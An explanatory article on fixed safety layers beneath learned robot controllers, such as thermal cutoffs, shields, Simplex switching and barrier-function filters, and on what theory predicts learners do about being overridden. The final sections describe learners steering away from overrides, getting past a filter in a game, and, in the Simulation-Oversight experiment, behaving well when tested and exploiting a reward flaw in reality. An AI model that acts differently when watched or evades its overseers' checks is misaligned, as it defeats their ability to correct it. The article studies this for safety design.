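# Hardwired safety layers beneath learned policies, and whether learning works around them

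## What is a hardwired safety layer, and where does it sit?

A hardwired safety layer is a mechanism, in hardware or fixed software, that is not itself learned and can change, block or cut off a learned controller's actions. One example is a temperature switch inside a robot's motor driver. Another is a program that checks each steering command on a drone and replaces those that would cause a crash. Engineers put such layers underneath learned controllers because nobody can read a neural network and guarantee what it will do in every situation, whereas they can test a small fixed mechanism and sometimes prove it correct. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) add the practical reason that engineers need not recheck the small mechanism each time they change the controller above it.

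A learned controller, or policy, is a function that turns what the system observes into an action. Engineers mostly train policies for walking robots through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Each action receives a score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes actions that lead to a higher total reward more likely. Trial and error can break real robots, so training usually takes place in a simulator. In *Olaf*, Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025) trained the policies for a robot version of Disney's animated snowman on 8,192 simulated copies at once, which took about two days on one graphics card. After training, engineers freeze the policy and copy it onto the real robot, a step called sim-to-real transfer. The policy first encounters conditions the simulator left out when it runs there.

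### The control stack of a walking robot

The Unitree G1 is a humanoid robot that is about 1.3 m tall and weighs about 35 kg. Inami, Sato and colleagues entered one in running races in Beijing in August 2026, and their paper, *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (2026), describes its control from the camera down to the motors. This section also draws on other robots and motor drivers for details that vary by make.

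The policy sits at the top and runs 50 times a second. Each time, it takes in the commanded speed and readings from the robot's own body, and outputs a target angle for each of 29 joints. It also outputs a torque to apply directly at the hip and knee joints that drive the robot forward.

It does not drive the motors itself. An onboard computer fills in the steps between successive targets to make 1,000 a second, and joint controllers turn each target into torque, which is turning force. The usual rule is:

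torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed

Kp works like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and Kd like a damper that resists motion. The joint controller measures angle and speed but doesn't check whether a movement is safe, so it is not a safety layer. It still affects what the policy learns. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) explains that the policy trains in closed loop with this controller and learns only from the combined effect of its own command and the controller's response.

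A smoothing filter is a fixed rule that slows or averages successive commands, using only the commands themselves and without checking whether they are safe. On the Olaf robot, software interpolates linearly between the policy's 50 commands a second to produce 600, then passes the result through a low-pass filter, which removes changes faster than about 37.5 cycles a second. A simple filter of that kind lags its input by roughly 4 milliseconds. Engineers use smoothing filters because reinforcement learning tends to produce commands that jump from one extreme to the other. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), which studies a cart that balances a pole, calls such a filter critical for protecting the laboratory's equipment. However, a smoothing filter does not block commands that push a robot slowly and steadily into a wall.

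The torque limit comes next. It is a fixed cap on the turning force, or the motor current, that a joint may produce. The G1's knee reaches at most 90 newton-metres on the standard model and 120 on the research version, according to MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree G1 User Manual*. Some designers scale the policy's output by the maximum torque. In *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026), also on a G1, an output of 1 shifts a joint's target by 0.25 × maximum torque ÷ Kp, where Kp is the spring stiffness. Multiplying that shift by Kp gives a requested torque of a quarter of the joint's maximum. This scaling keeps ordinary outputs within bounds but doesn't enforce the limit, since an output of 5, or a joint already far from its resting angle, could still result in a request above it.

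Hard limits are usually built into the firmware of the motor driver, the small circuit board that feeds current to the motor. *Output limit reason reporting* (2025), a developer's post on one such driver, describes how the driver clips torque that exceeds the maximum and, when a joint is outside its permitted range, restricts only torque that would push it further out. mjbots' *moteus Brushless Servo Documentation* lists control loop rates of 15 to 30 kHz, so a driver of that type recomputes its output 300 to 600 times for every decision of a 50 Hz policy.

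The same firmware often holds an interlock, which stops or disables the machine when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. A thermal cutoff is an interlock for heat. Inami and colleagues saw the G1's firmware stop the motors when a driver's power transistors reached about 130 °C, and they added a speed limiter that acts ten degrees below that. The cutoff switches quickly, but heat builds up over seconds or minutes, so the torque that caused a shutdown may have been applied thousands of policy decisions earlier. The cutoff protects the motor and its electronics but doesn't protect the robot from falling. Before the team changed anything, it stopped the motors after about 50 m of running, and the G1 fell over.

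The last of these is the emergency stop, which takes no measurements and acts only when a person triggers it. On the G1, the operator presses two buttons on the remote control. The joints then go into a damping mode, in which they resist motion without holding a pose, and the robot sinks to the ground. A moving robot keeps going while the operator reacts, and then travels some further distance before it stops. Rainbow Robotics, in its *emergency stop procedures*, tells users of its legged robot to allow up to about a metre for safety-related stops on flat ground, and more on slopes.

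Apart from that button, the lower control loops run faster but use less information. The motor driver responds in microseconds, but its readings aren't enough to tell a stair from a wall.

### Layers that look ahead

None of these mechanisms predicts where the robot is heading. A second family does, and it rests on the idea of a safe set: the states from which some sequence of actions can avoid failure indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no braking can save it, so it is already outside the safe set. (Mathematicians call such a set controlled-invariant.)

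A safety filter is a layer for continuous systems, such as vehicles and robot joints, that changes an action only when it would lead out of the safe set. Aerospace engineers call this run-time assurance. A shield similarly removes or replaces unsafe actions, using a formal safety rule and a finite model of the environment to identify them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a delivery drone on a grid of city blocks, where the shield forbids any move after which the wind could carry the drone into a building. Some of these layers hand control to a simple, trusted backup controller when the policy's action fails the check. An intervention is any instance of a layer changing or blocking the policy's action. Authors use "shield" and "run-time assurance" loosely, often for the same thing.

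The same safety layer design can sit beneath a human pilot or a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system then overrode the pilot, rolled the wings level and pulled up, with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

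Software agents, which are programs that let a language model run commands, edit files or call other services, have counterparts to these mechanisms. A permission rule allows some requested actions and refuses others, so an agent might be able to read files but not delete them. A sandbox limits which files and networks the agent can reach, whatever it requests. A halt command stops the agent's process from outside, like an emergency stop. Measurement is the hard part, because a permission rule has to detect a harmful command however it is written, while a thermal cutoff only compares two numbers.

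### Where the idea comes from

Factories used interlocks long before they used machines that learn. A familiar example is a gate around a press or robot cell, with a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the gate.

The picture of robot control as a stack of layers owes much to *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986). Brooks built the lowest layer first, to do nothing but avoid contact with objects, then debugged it thoroughly and never altered it. He added layers for wandering, exploring and making maps on top of it. That fixed bottom layer looks like an ancestor of today's safety layers, but a safety layer can override whatever sits above it, while in Brooks's design higher layers could suppress the outputs of lower ones and feed their own data into them.

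The last term comes from the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw's doctoral thesis (2008) traces the architecture to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", which describes switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. In the original design, as Mehmood et al. (2021) describe it, a decision module monitors the system's state and switches from the advanced (high-performance) controller to the baseline (high-assurance) one if the advanced controller could cause a safety violation. Engineers have to trust the baseline controller and the decision module but not the advanced controller, so the architecture suits neural networks, although it wasn't designed around them.

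People also call these layers reflexes, after the spinal reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove before the brain has registered pain. Both are local, fast and fixed responses, but they differ in two ways. The brain can suppress many reflexes, which is how a cook carries a hot dish to the table, while a policy ordinarily has no way to suppress a thermal cutoff. Also, a child has its reflexes the whole time it is learning to walk, but a robot's policy may have been trained in a simulator that had no cutoff.

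### What a learner can do about the layer

A policy that trains or works above a fixed layer can end up in one of five relations to it.

- It can ignore the layer. The G1 in Beijing at first ran as it had learned to run, until the firmware stopped its motors.
- It can come to depend on the layer. A drone whose shield always braked for it in simulation might never learn to brake, and would crash once somebody took the shield away.
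- It can stay clear. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, rewarded a four-legged robot's policy for cooler gaits, and with a load on its back it walked until the battery was empty, where an ordinary policy overheated after 19 minutes.
- It can trigger the layer. If every second of an episode costs reward, a policy could learn to trip an interlock because the shutdown ends the episode.
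- It can find a gap, meaning a situation in which the layer fails to stop what its designers built it to stop. An arm behind a filter that checks only the position of the hand might learn a shortcut that swings the elbow into a shelf.

None of this requires intent, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior tends to precede reward, including behavior that triggers an intervention. Designers can encourage the policy to avoid triggering the layer by adding an intervention penalty, which is a deduction from the reward each time the layer intervenes during training.

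### Training, deployment or both

Which of the five appears depends a good deal on when the layer was present. A layer that exists only on the real machine cannot have shaped a policy trained in simulation, so the policy ignores it by default. Heat is the typical case, because a simulated episode lasts seconds and a motor takes tens of minutes to reach a steady working temperature. Inami and colleagues left temperature out of the policy's observations and rewards because they judged it too difficult to simulate.

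Adding a safety layer only after training can also hurt the policy's task performance. *FAITH* (2026) reports an experiment in simple simulated tasks in which the policy was trained without the safety filter changing its actions. Its task score fell because it had not adapted to those changes. Safety also fell slightly, but that result may not apply to hardwired layers. The filter in the experiment was itself learned, and the suggested cause was that the policy's unsafe actions had made the filter harder to train.

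If a safety layer is used in training and then removed, the danger is dependence, meaning that the policy loses safety or success without it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, concluded that training with run-time assurance always carries this risk. By contrast, *Learning When to Act* (2026) keeps its safety shield on in deployment and treats the policy's ability to rely on it as an advantage.

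The two positions are compatible as long as the layer never fails and the machine never runs without it. If the layer is on during both training and deployment, a policy that relies on it can look the same as one that would be safe alone. To tell them apart, Hamilton and colleagues evaluated their policies with the layer on and with it off.

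## How do shields and safety filters decide when to override?

The main designs of shield and safety filter all check whether the machine could still avoid failure after a given action. They compute this differently, which affects how early and how strongly they intervene.

### The safe set

A safety filter that blocked only actions causing immediate failure would intervene too late for a machine with momentum, such as a speeding car two feet from a wall. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

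Take a robot driving straight at a wall. It is d metres away, approaches at v metres per second and can brake at no more than a = 2 m/s². Stopping takes v²/(2a) metres, which is 1 m at a speed of 2 m/s and 4 m at 4 m/s. The useful quantity is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/(2a)

If h is zero or more, the robot can still stop in time. If h is negative, it can't.

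Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give the general definition. The states that break no rule form the constraint set, which for the robot means d ≥ 0. A set of states S is a safe set if it meets two conditions:

- S lies entirely inside the constraint set.
- From every state in S, at least one sequence of allowed actions keeps the machine in S forever.

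The largest set that meets both conditions is the maximal safe set. For a robot moving towards the wall, it is exactly the set of states with h ≥ 0. The set depends on the robot as well as the wall. Worn brakes shrink it, and the ability to steer around the wall would enlarge it.

Nobody can check "forever" by trying every sequence of actions. Nagumo's theorem replaces that search with a check at the edge of the set. If h is smooth enough, the set is controlled-invariant exactly when, at every point where h = 0, some allowed action stops h from falling. For the robot, let u be its acceleration towards the wall, so that braking is negative. Then

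dh/dt = −v − (v/a) × u = −v(1 + u/a)

Full braking (u = −a) makes the right-hand side zero, so the robot can stay on the edge of the set but has no margin.

For more complicated machines, a computer can work out the maximal safe set on a grid. The standard method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, finds the control in each state that keeps the machine as far from failure as possible, and records how close to failure it comes at the worst moment. Wang and colleagues did this for a simulated car on a race track, and the safe region shrank away from the track's edges as the car's speed rose. The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) puts the practical limit at four variables, and the race car has five. A Unitree G1 has 29 joints, whose angles and speeds alone make 58 variables. Engineers therefore usually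 compute a smaller safe set or use a method that doesn't require computing one.

### Shields

A shield's finite model lists the possible states, the actions available in each and where each action can lead. In a small model of the wall problem, the robot has some number of free cells in front of it and moves a whole number of cells per step. Before each step, it can lower its speed by one, keep it or raise it by one. It crashes if it moves more cells than are free.

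The computation starts from the crash and works backwards:

1. Mark every crash state as unsafe.
2. Mark as dangerous every state in which all actions lead to a marked state. At speed 3 with one free cell, even braking carries the robot two cells, so it crashes.
3. Repeat with the longer list. At speed 3 with two free cells, braking brings the robot right up to the wall at speed 2, and the previous round has already marked that state.
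4. Stop when a round adds nothing new.

The states left unmarked form the safe set. For example, speed 3 with three free cells is safe because the robot has just enough room to stop. The shield permits an action only if it leads to another safe state. At speed 3 with six free cells, it permits braking or keeping speed but forbids speeding up.

The environment can also change in ways the agent doesn't control. In the delivery drone example of *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the shield's designers treat the wind as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome. A state is dangerous if, whatever the drone does, the wind can respond in a way that leads to a marked state. The time needed to find the dangerous states grows only in proportion to the size of the model, and the best current methods handle billions of states, but a realistic environment can have far more.

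A shield of this kind gives an absolute guarantee within its model, but it ignores how likely a failure is, so a one-in-a-million gust can rule out an action just as a steady breeze can. The alternative is to allow an action if the probability of failure within a set number of steps stays below a threshold. The same article tested this on a drone that had a 5% chance of being blown off course. A threshold of zero sent the drone on the longest route, around a building. Thresholds of 3% and 5% let it fly between the buildings and led to a higher final reward.

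A probabilistic shield can permit a series of actions that together exceed its risk limit. In the article's example, action A never fails, action B fails 10% of the time, and the rule allows a 10% chance of failure over four steps. The shield permits B at every step because its calculation assumes that the policy will choose A from then on. A policy that chooses B all four times has a 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% chance of failing. A shield could instead track the risks already taken, but such shields tend to be more restrictive and harder to compute.

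Shields can act before or after the policy chooses. With masking, or pre-shielding, the shield supplies a list of permitted actions and the policy picks one. With replacement, or post-shielding, the policy picks freely and the shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Masking requires a training algorithm that accepts such a list, while replacement works with any algorithm.

Until recently, using a shield required expertise in formal modelling. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to remove that requirement for MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds. Their extension, MiniGridSafe, adds hazards such as slippery tiles and moving adversaries, and writes the formal model automatically. A second tool, TempestPy, calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training starts. The user sets a risk threshold, and if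 no action meets it, the shield permits only the least risky ones.

In one test, a policy had to cross tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping sideways. Pranger and Könighofer trained it with a shield that masked actions, at thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, and without a shield. The shielded policies earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. The unshielded policy eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. In a second test, with an adversary that could catch the policy's character, the unshielded policy never learned to escape.

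These are favourable conditions. The tool has to list every state explicitly, so it only works for small worlds. The shield's model also matches MiniGridSafe's world by construction, which no model of a real robot does.

### Switching to a backup controller

A Simplex filter does not work out which actions are allowed. It only tests the one that the policy has chosen. The version in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) has three steps:

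1. Predict the state that the policy's action would lead to by the next check.
2. Test whether that state is in the safe set.
3. If it is, pass the action on unchanged. Otherwise, send the backup controller's action.

Step 2 can use a formula for the safe set, such as h ≥ 0. If no formula is available, the filter can simulate the backup controller from the predicted state. The state passes if the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill for a ground robot. For machines that cannot just stop, Hobbs and colleagues suggest a loiter circle for an aeroplane and a safe orbit for a spacecraft. Simulation suits complicated machines because it checks one path at a time, but the prediction becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs.

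Suppose the robot is 1.5 m from the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s, so h = 0.5 m. The policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s² towards the wall, and a Simplex filter checks every 0.1 s. The first command would leave the robot 1.295 m from the wall at 2.1 m/s, needing 1.10 m to stop, so the filter lets it pass. The same command again would leave the robot 1.08 m away at 2.2 m/s, needing 1.21 m, so the filter rejects it and brakes at the full 2 m/s². If the filter keeps braking, the robot stops about 0.19 m from the wall.

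Whether the filter keeps braking depends on whether it is latched. An unlatched filter returns control to the policy as soon as the policy's action passes the test again. If the policy keeps outputting 1 m/s², the filter brakes for half a second, until the robot has slowed to 1.1 m/s, lets one acceleration through and then brakes fully again. Engineers call this chatter, and it wears out actuators and jolts passengers. A latched filter leaves the backup controller in charge until some separate condition is met. For example, the F-16's ground-collision system holds its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

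A safety system can be designed to intervene late. To decide when the F-16 system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they were no longer comfortable. Based on the results, engineers decided that an intervention with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

Simplex guarantees that a machine that starts in the safe set stays there, whatever the policy outputs, provided that the model is right. The safe set includes only the states from which the backup controller can rescue the machine. If the backup can only brake, the filter will stop a robot that could easily have swerved. One remedy is to give the backup more manoeuvres. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system has one, while a related system for avoiding other aircraft evaluates nine.

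### Control barrier functions

Simplex takes no notice of a shrinking margin until the margin is about to run out. A control barrier function filter limits how fast the margin may shrink. Its condition is

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is the decay rate, which the engineer chooses. (The general version replaces γh with any function of h that is zero at zero and strictly increasing.) When h is large, the margin may fall quickly. As h approaches zero it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition.

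For the robot, dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a). With a decay rate of 1 per second, the condition becomes v(1 + u/a) ≤ h, or

u ≤ a(h/v − 1)

At 1.5 m from the wall and 2 m/s, the acceleration limit is 2 × (0.5/2 − 1) = −1.5 m/s². The policy's output of +1 m/s² exceeds this limit, so the filter replaces it with the nearest allowed value, and the robot immediately brakes at 1.5 m/s².

A machine with several motors has many ways to meet the condition. The filter picks one by solving a small optimisation problem:

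minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

This is a quadratic program as long as the inputs affect the machine's motion linearly, and a computer can solve it in real time. With one condition and no motor limits, a formula gives the solution. Let dh/dt = p + q·u, where p is the part the motors cannot affect at that instant. If the policy's action misses the condition by s, the filter adds s × q/‖q‖² to it. For the robot, p = −2, q = −1 and s = 2.5, so the filtered action is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 m/s².

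The table shows what each filter does from the same starting point if the policy outputs +1 m/s² throughout, the Simplex filter is unlatched, and the barrier filter updates continuously.

| Time (s) | Simplex: speed (m/s) | Simplex: command (m/s²) | Barrier: speed (m/s) | Barrier: command (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | +1 | 2.00 | −1.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | −2 | 1.85 | −1.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | −2 | 1.24 | −1.51 |
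| 0.6 | 1.1 | +1 | 1.09 | −1.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | −2 | 0.94 | −1.47 |

The barrier filter brakes steadily and never needs full force. Its first correction is large only because the robot starts close to the wall. If the filter had run throughout the approach at 2 m/s, it would have started reducing the acceleration 4 m from the wall. It would have allowed half of the acceleration the policy commanded at 3.5 m and none at 3 m.

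To act smoothly, the filter interferes at 4 m, even though the robot needs only 1 m to stop. This may get in the way of useful work, such as parking quickly or reaching for a shelf. Raising the decay rate makes the filter more permissive. At 10 per second, it would let the robot accelerate at 1 m/s² until about 1.3 m from the wall and would then have to brake much harder, similar to the switch.

Finding h is the hard part. Wang and colleagues note that there is no universal recipe, although building a filter from a known h is fairly straightforward. For the robot, the distance d doesn't work as h because it changes at the rate −v, which does not contain u, so braking cannot affect that rate at a given instant. The choice of h must also account for the motors' limits. With h = d − v²/(2a), the condition never requires more than full braking while h ≥ 0. A badly chosen h could require more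 than the motors can deliver, leaving the optimisation problem with no solution. Many valid choices also give a safe set smaller than the maximal one, so the filter blocks some safe actions.

The condition above applies at every instant, but a filter running on a computer holds each command until its next update. A stepwise version of the condition limits h at the next step instead. The resulting problem is usually no longer a quadratic program and is harder to solve.

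### Predictive filters

Each time it runs, a predictive filter looks for a safe plan whose first action is as close as possible to the policy's. The plan must break no rules for a fixed number of steps and end in a state that is safe indefinitely, such as a standstill. The filter carries out only the first action and stores the rest. If it can't find a new plan at the next update, it follows the stored one, which it has already verified. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applied this approach to racing cars, which have to drive close to their physical limits.

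With the wall robot, the filter first checks a plan to accelerate for 0.1 s and then brake fully. That plan ends 19 cm short of the wall, so the filter passes the policy's command and stores the braking sequence. At the next update, no safe plan starts with accelerating again, and the nearest safe action is gentle braking at about 0.16 m/s². This uses up the whole margin, so only full braking is safe from then on, and the robot comes to rest just touching the wall. Choosing the smallest correction at each moment can therefore produce the most abrupt stop overall, and a practical design would add a buffer.

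These filters can also be too cautious if they don't look far enough ahead. Half a second of full braking takes 1 m/s off the robot's speed, so a filter with a half-second horizon can't find a plan that stops the robot from 2 m/s, even if the wall is 100 m away. Longer horizons fix this but take more computing time.

The search can also fail when a filter of this kind treats several obstacles as strict limits. In *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2024) noted that it then often finds no solution. They worked on robots that use a laser scanner to navigate among obstacles. The formulation they criticised also did not require each plan to end in a safe state, so following an old plan would not necessarily have been safe either. Their version replaced the strict limits with penalties, and a second learned policy adjusted the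 weights. In simulation, robots reached more goals than with standard shields and collided less than with methods that learn the constraints. But the penalties do not rule out collisions, and part of the safety layer is now learned.

A more recent review, *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), compares the sets of situations in which three designs that rely on a backup controller leave the policy alone. This is a useful measure of caution because two filters can both prevent every crash but differ greatly in how often they interfere.

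### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sorted 47 papers by what the safety layer does to the policy's action. Replacement swaps the action for a safe one, chosen by a backup controller or at random, that need not resemble the original. Projection moves the action to the nearest safe one. Masking limits the policy to safe actions before it chooses. Simplex filters use replacement, barrier and predictive filters usually use projection, and shields can use masking or replacement.

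Replacement, projection and masking would each give the wall robot a different acceleration. Suppose its motors can produce accelerations from −2 to +2 m/s², and the barrier condition allows only −2 to −1.5 at the starting point. If the policy outputs +1, replacement with full braking changes it to −2, and projection changes it to −1.5. Krasowski and colleagues' version of masking for continuous actions squeezes the policy's whole range into the safe range, which would turn +1 into −1.625. (Strictly, their version requires the two ranges to have the same midpoint, and these do not.) Squeezing also changes outputs that were already safe, so −1.8 would become −1.975. Replacement and projection do not change safe outputs, but projection affects learning in a different way, because it moves every rejected action to the edge of the safe range.

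In their 2022 experiments with a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, all three methods prevented every safety violation during training, while unprotected policies kept failing even after training had settled. Replacement earned the highest average reward on the drone task. Pranger and Könighofer's 2026 results with masking also support protection during training, although a few failures still occurred when the shield threshold was above zero.

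### When the model is wrong

Each of these guarantees assumes that the filter's model is accurate. Suppose the floor is slippery and the robot can brake at only 1.5 m/s², while its filter assumes 2 m/s². The Simplex filter starts braking when the robot is 1.295 m from the wall and moving at 2.1 m/s, but the robot now needs 1.47 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.7 m/s. The barrier filter happens to prevent the crash because it started braking 0.1 s earlier and the robot never sped up, but its guarantee doesn't cover this case.

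The usual remedy is to bound the error and require safety for every error within the bound. Wang and colleagues describe a version that treats the disturbance as an opponent, much as a shield treats the wind. A wider bound protects against larger errors but restricts the policy more. For example, if the designers of the wall robot assume braking of 1.5 m/s², the filter allows 1.33 m for stopping from 2 m/s instead of 1 m. The robot is then safe on the slippery floor, but on a dry floor the filter brakes earlier than necessary.

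No bound helps with something the model leaves out. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a vision system, where a shield can guarantee that the machine never enters a state labelled "collision" but not that the camera's software has correctly identified the object ahead.

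## What does theory predict a learner will do about being overridden?

When a safety layer overrides a policy during training, it changes both what the machine does and the experience the policy learns from. The theory of how learners respond mostly covers environments with only a handful of states, where exact proofs are possible. It predicts that some algorithms will ignore overrides and others will learn to avoid them, and that the difference can depend on a single line of code.

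### Safely interruptible agents

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it earns more reward. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing. A learner that treats the shutdowns as part of the task has a reason to stay indoors, although nobody meant to change the task.

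Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change of policy and not as an event in the world. While it lasts, the robot follows an interruption policy, such as "stop moving". The probability of taking an action a in state s becomes

θI(s) × π_int(a | s) + (1 − θI(s)) × π(a | s)

Here π is the learned policy, π_int is the interruption policy, and I(s), a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly state s triggers an interruption. The factor θ keeps the probability of interruption below 1 during learning and rises towards 1 over time. Without it, the learner might never get to try some actions.

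A learner is safely interruptible if it eventually acts as if people will never interrupt it again, however often they have done so before. Such a learner neither avoids nor seeks interruptions.

One of the proofs uses a world with two states. In the first, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the learner there, while action a earns 1 and leads to the second state. There, a earns 1 again, but half the time an interruption forces the learner to take b, which earns 0. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and always choosing b is worth 1.8. With interruptions, always choosing a is worth less than 1.75. The policy that collects the most reward therefore stays in the first state, where nothing interrupts it, but a safely interruptible learner has to keep choosing a.

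Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, is safely interruptible. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, is not, but a small change makes it so. They also proved the property for an idealised learner that can cope with any deterministic computable world, which is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent would have to resist being shut down. They left open whether policy-search methods are safely interruptible. These methods include the policy-gradient algorithms that engineers use on most walking robots.

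### Modified actions and two incentives

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis from interruptions to any change in a policy's actions. The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A modified-action Markov decision process adds one more element:

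P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that the machine executes action a in state s, given policy π

The virtual policy, π, is the policy as written, and the empirical policy, P_A, is the policy as executed. Without a safety layer, they are the same. A shield that masks actions sets P_A to zero for each forbidden action and divides the remaining probability among the permitted ones. The model also covers worn motors and random exploration. Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who tests the policy in one situation before allowing it to act in another.

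Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways in which training might produce a policy that avoids overrides:

- With an adversarial state incentive, training favours policies that steer towards states where overrides restrict them less. Disabling an off switch in advance is one example.
- With an adversarial policy incentive, training favours policies whose own actions or structure avoid the override in the present step, such as a network that only appears harmless to an inspector.

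In an experiment with the video game Road Runner, for example, an agent learned actions that got past a learned filter.

"Adversarial" is a harsh word for some of this behavior. A robot that keeps well away from walls so that its filter never needs to brake also fits the first definition. The mathematics does not distinguish between avoiding situations that trigger a safety layer and disabling the layer, since both reduce how much the learner loses to overrides.

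These incentives belong to the training process. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. By that definition, the training process counts as an agent, but a frozen policy generally doesn't, because it can't adapt to a layer added later.

Langlois and Everitt identified the incentives from cause-and-effect diagrams. Kenton and colleagues showed that the same diagram can support opposite conclusions about a recommender system, depending on how its designers built one component. They think the method is reliable only if no part of the system except the decisions adapts to other parts. A factory-set thermal cutoff would probably meet this condition, but a filter that engineers retune after watching the policy might not. The main results about which algorithms ignore overrides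 don't depend on the diagrams, because they follow from the algorithms' equations.

### Why Q-learning ignores overrides

Q-learning keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every action in every state. The entry estimates the total reward that will follow if the machine takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

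Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and α sets the size of the adjustment. The maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state.

At the wall robot's starting point, the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², but the barrier filter makes the robot brake at 1.5 m/s². An override like this could affect the update in two places.

The first is which entry the algorithm adjusts. If the algorithm records the executed action, it updates the entry for braking, which is accurate because braking from this state has the same result whether the policy or the filter chose it. The entry for accelerating, which the policy requested and the filter rejected, doesn't change.

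The second is the value of the next state. The maximum takes the best entry in the table, even if the filter would block the corresponding action.

P_A therefore does not appear in the rule. The filter only affects how often each entry gets updated. If the machine still executes every action in every state again and again, the table converges to the values for a world without a filter. In the two-state example, the Q-learning values converge to 2 for a and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for b, however often interruptions occur.

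### Sarsa and evolution strategies

Sarsa replaces the maximum in Q-learning's target with the value of a particular next action, so its target is r + γ × Q(s′, a′). In an ordinary Markov decision process, a′ is the action the policy takes next. With a safety layer, a′ could be either the action the policy proposes or the action that is executed after any override.

Virtual Sarsa draws the next action, a′, from the policy as written, even if the layer then executes a different action. It converges to the same values as Q-learning and also ignores overrides. It is essentially Orseau and Armstrong's modified version of Sarsa.

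Empirical Sarsa updates its values using the action that the machine actually executes. If the layer brakes in the next state, the lower value of braking carries back to the action that led there, so the values reflect future overrides. But the algorithm chooses its current action as if the machine would execute any action in the table. It therefore has the state incentive but not the policy incentive. Langlois and Everitt also constructed a case in which the algorithm never settles, because every policy produces values that make some other policy the better choice.

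Evolution strategies run many slightly different policies, measure the total reward of each and move towards the better ones, without using a table. Any effect the layer has on total reward influences which policies are favoured, so both incentives are present. Langlois and Everitt call this objective "reward maximisation".

An algorithm can learn on-policy, from its own current behaviour, or off-policy, from any behaviour, but this distinction doesn't predict whether it will ignore overrides. Earlier work had suggested that it explained the difference between Sarsa, which is on-policy, and Q-learning, which is off-policy. However, virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides.

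### A supervisor that tests in simulation

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment, Simulation-Oversight, in which these algorithms learn different policies. The policy first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. One time in ten, it gets the opposite of what it chose. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward:

- In simulation, completing earns 0 and exploiting earns 1.
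- In reality, completing earns 2 and exploiting earns 3.
- Aborting earns −3 anywhere.

Whenever the policy reaches reality, a supervisor first checks whether it would exploit the flaw in simulation. If so, the supervisor forces the policy to abort.

Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and every run of a given algorithm produced the same policy. The average rewards in the table follow from the rewards above and the one-in-ten swap.

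| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

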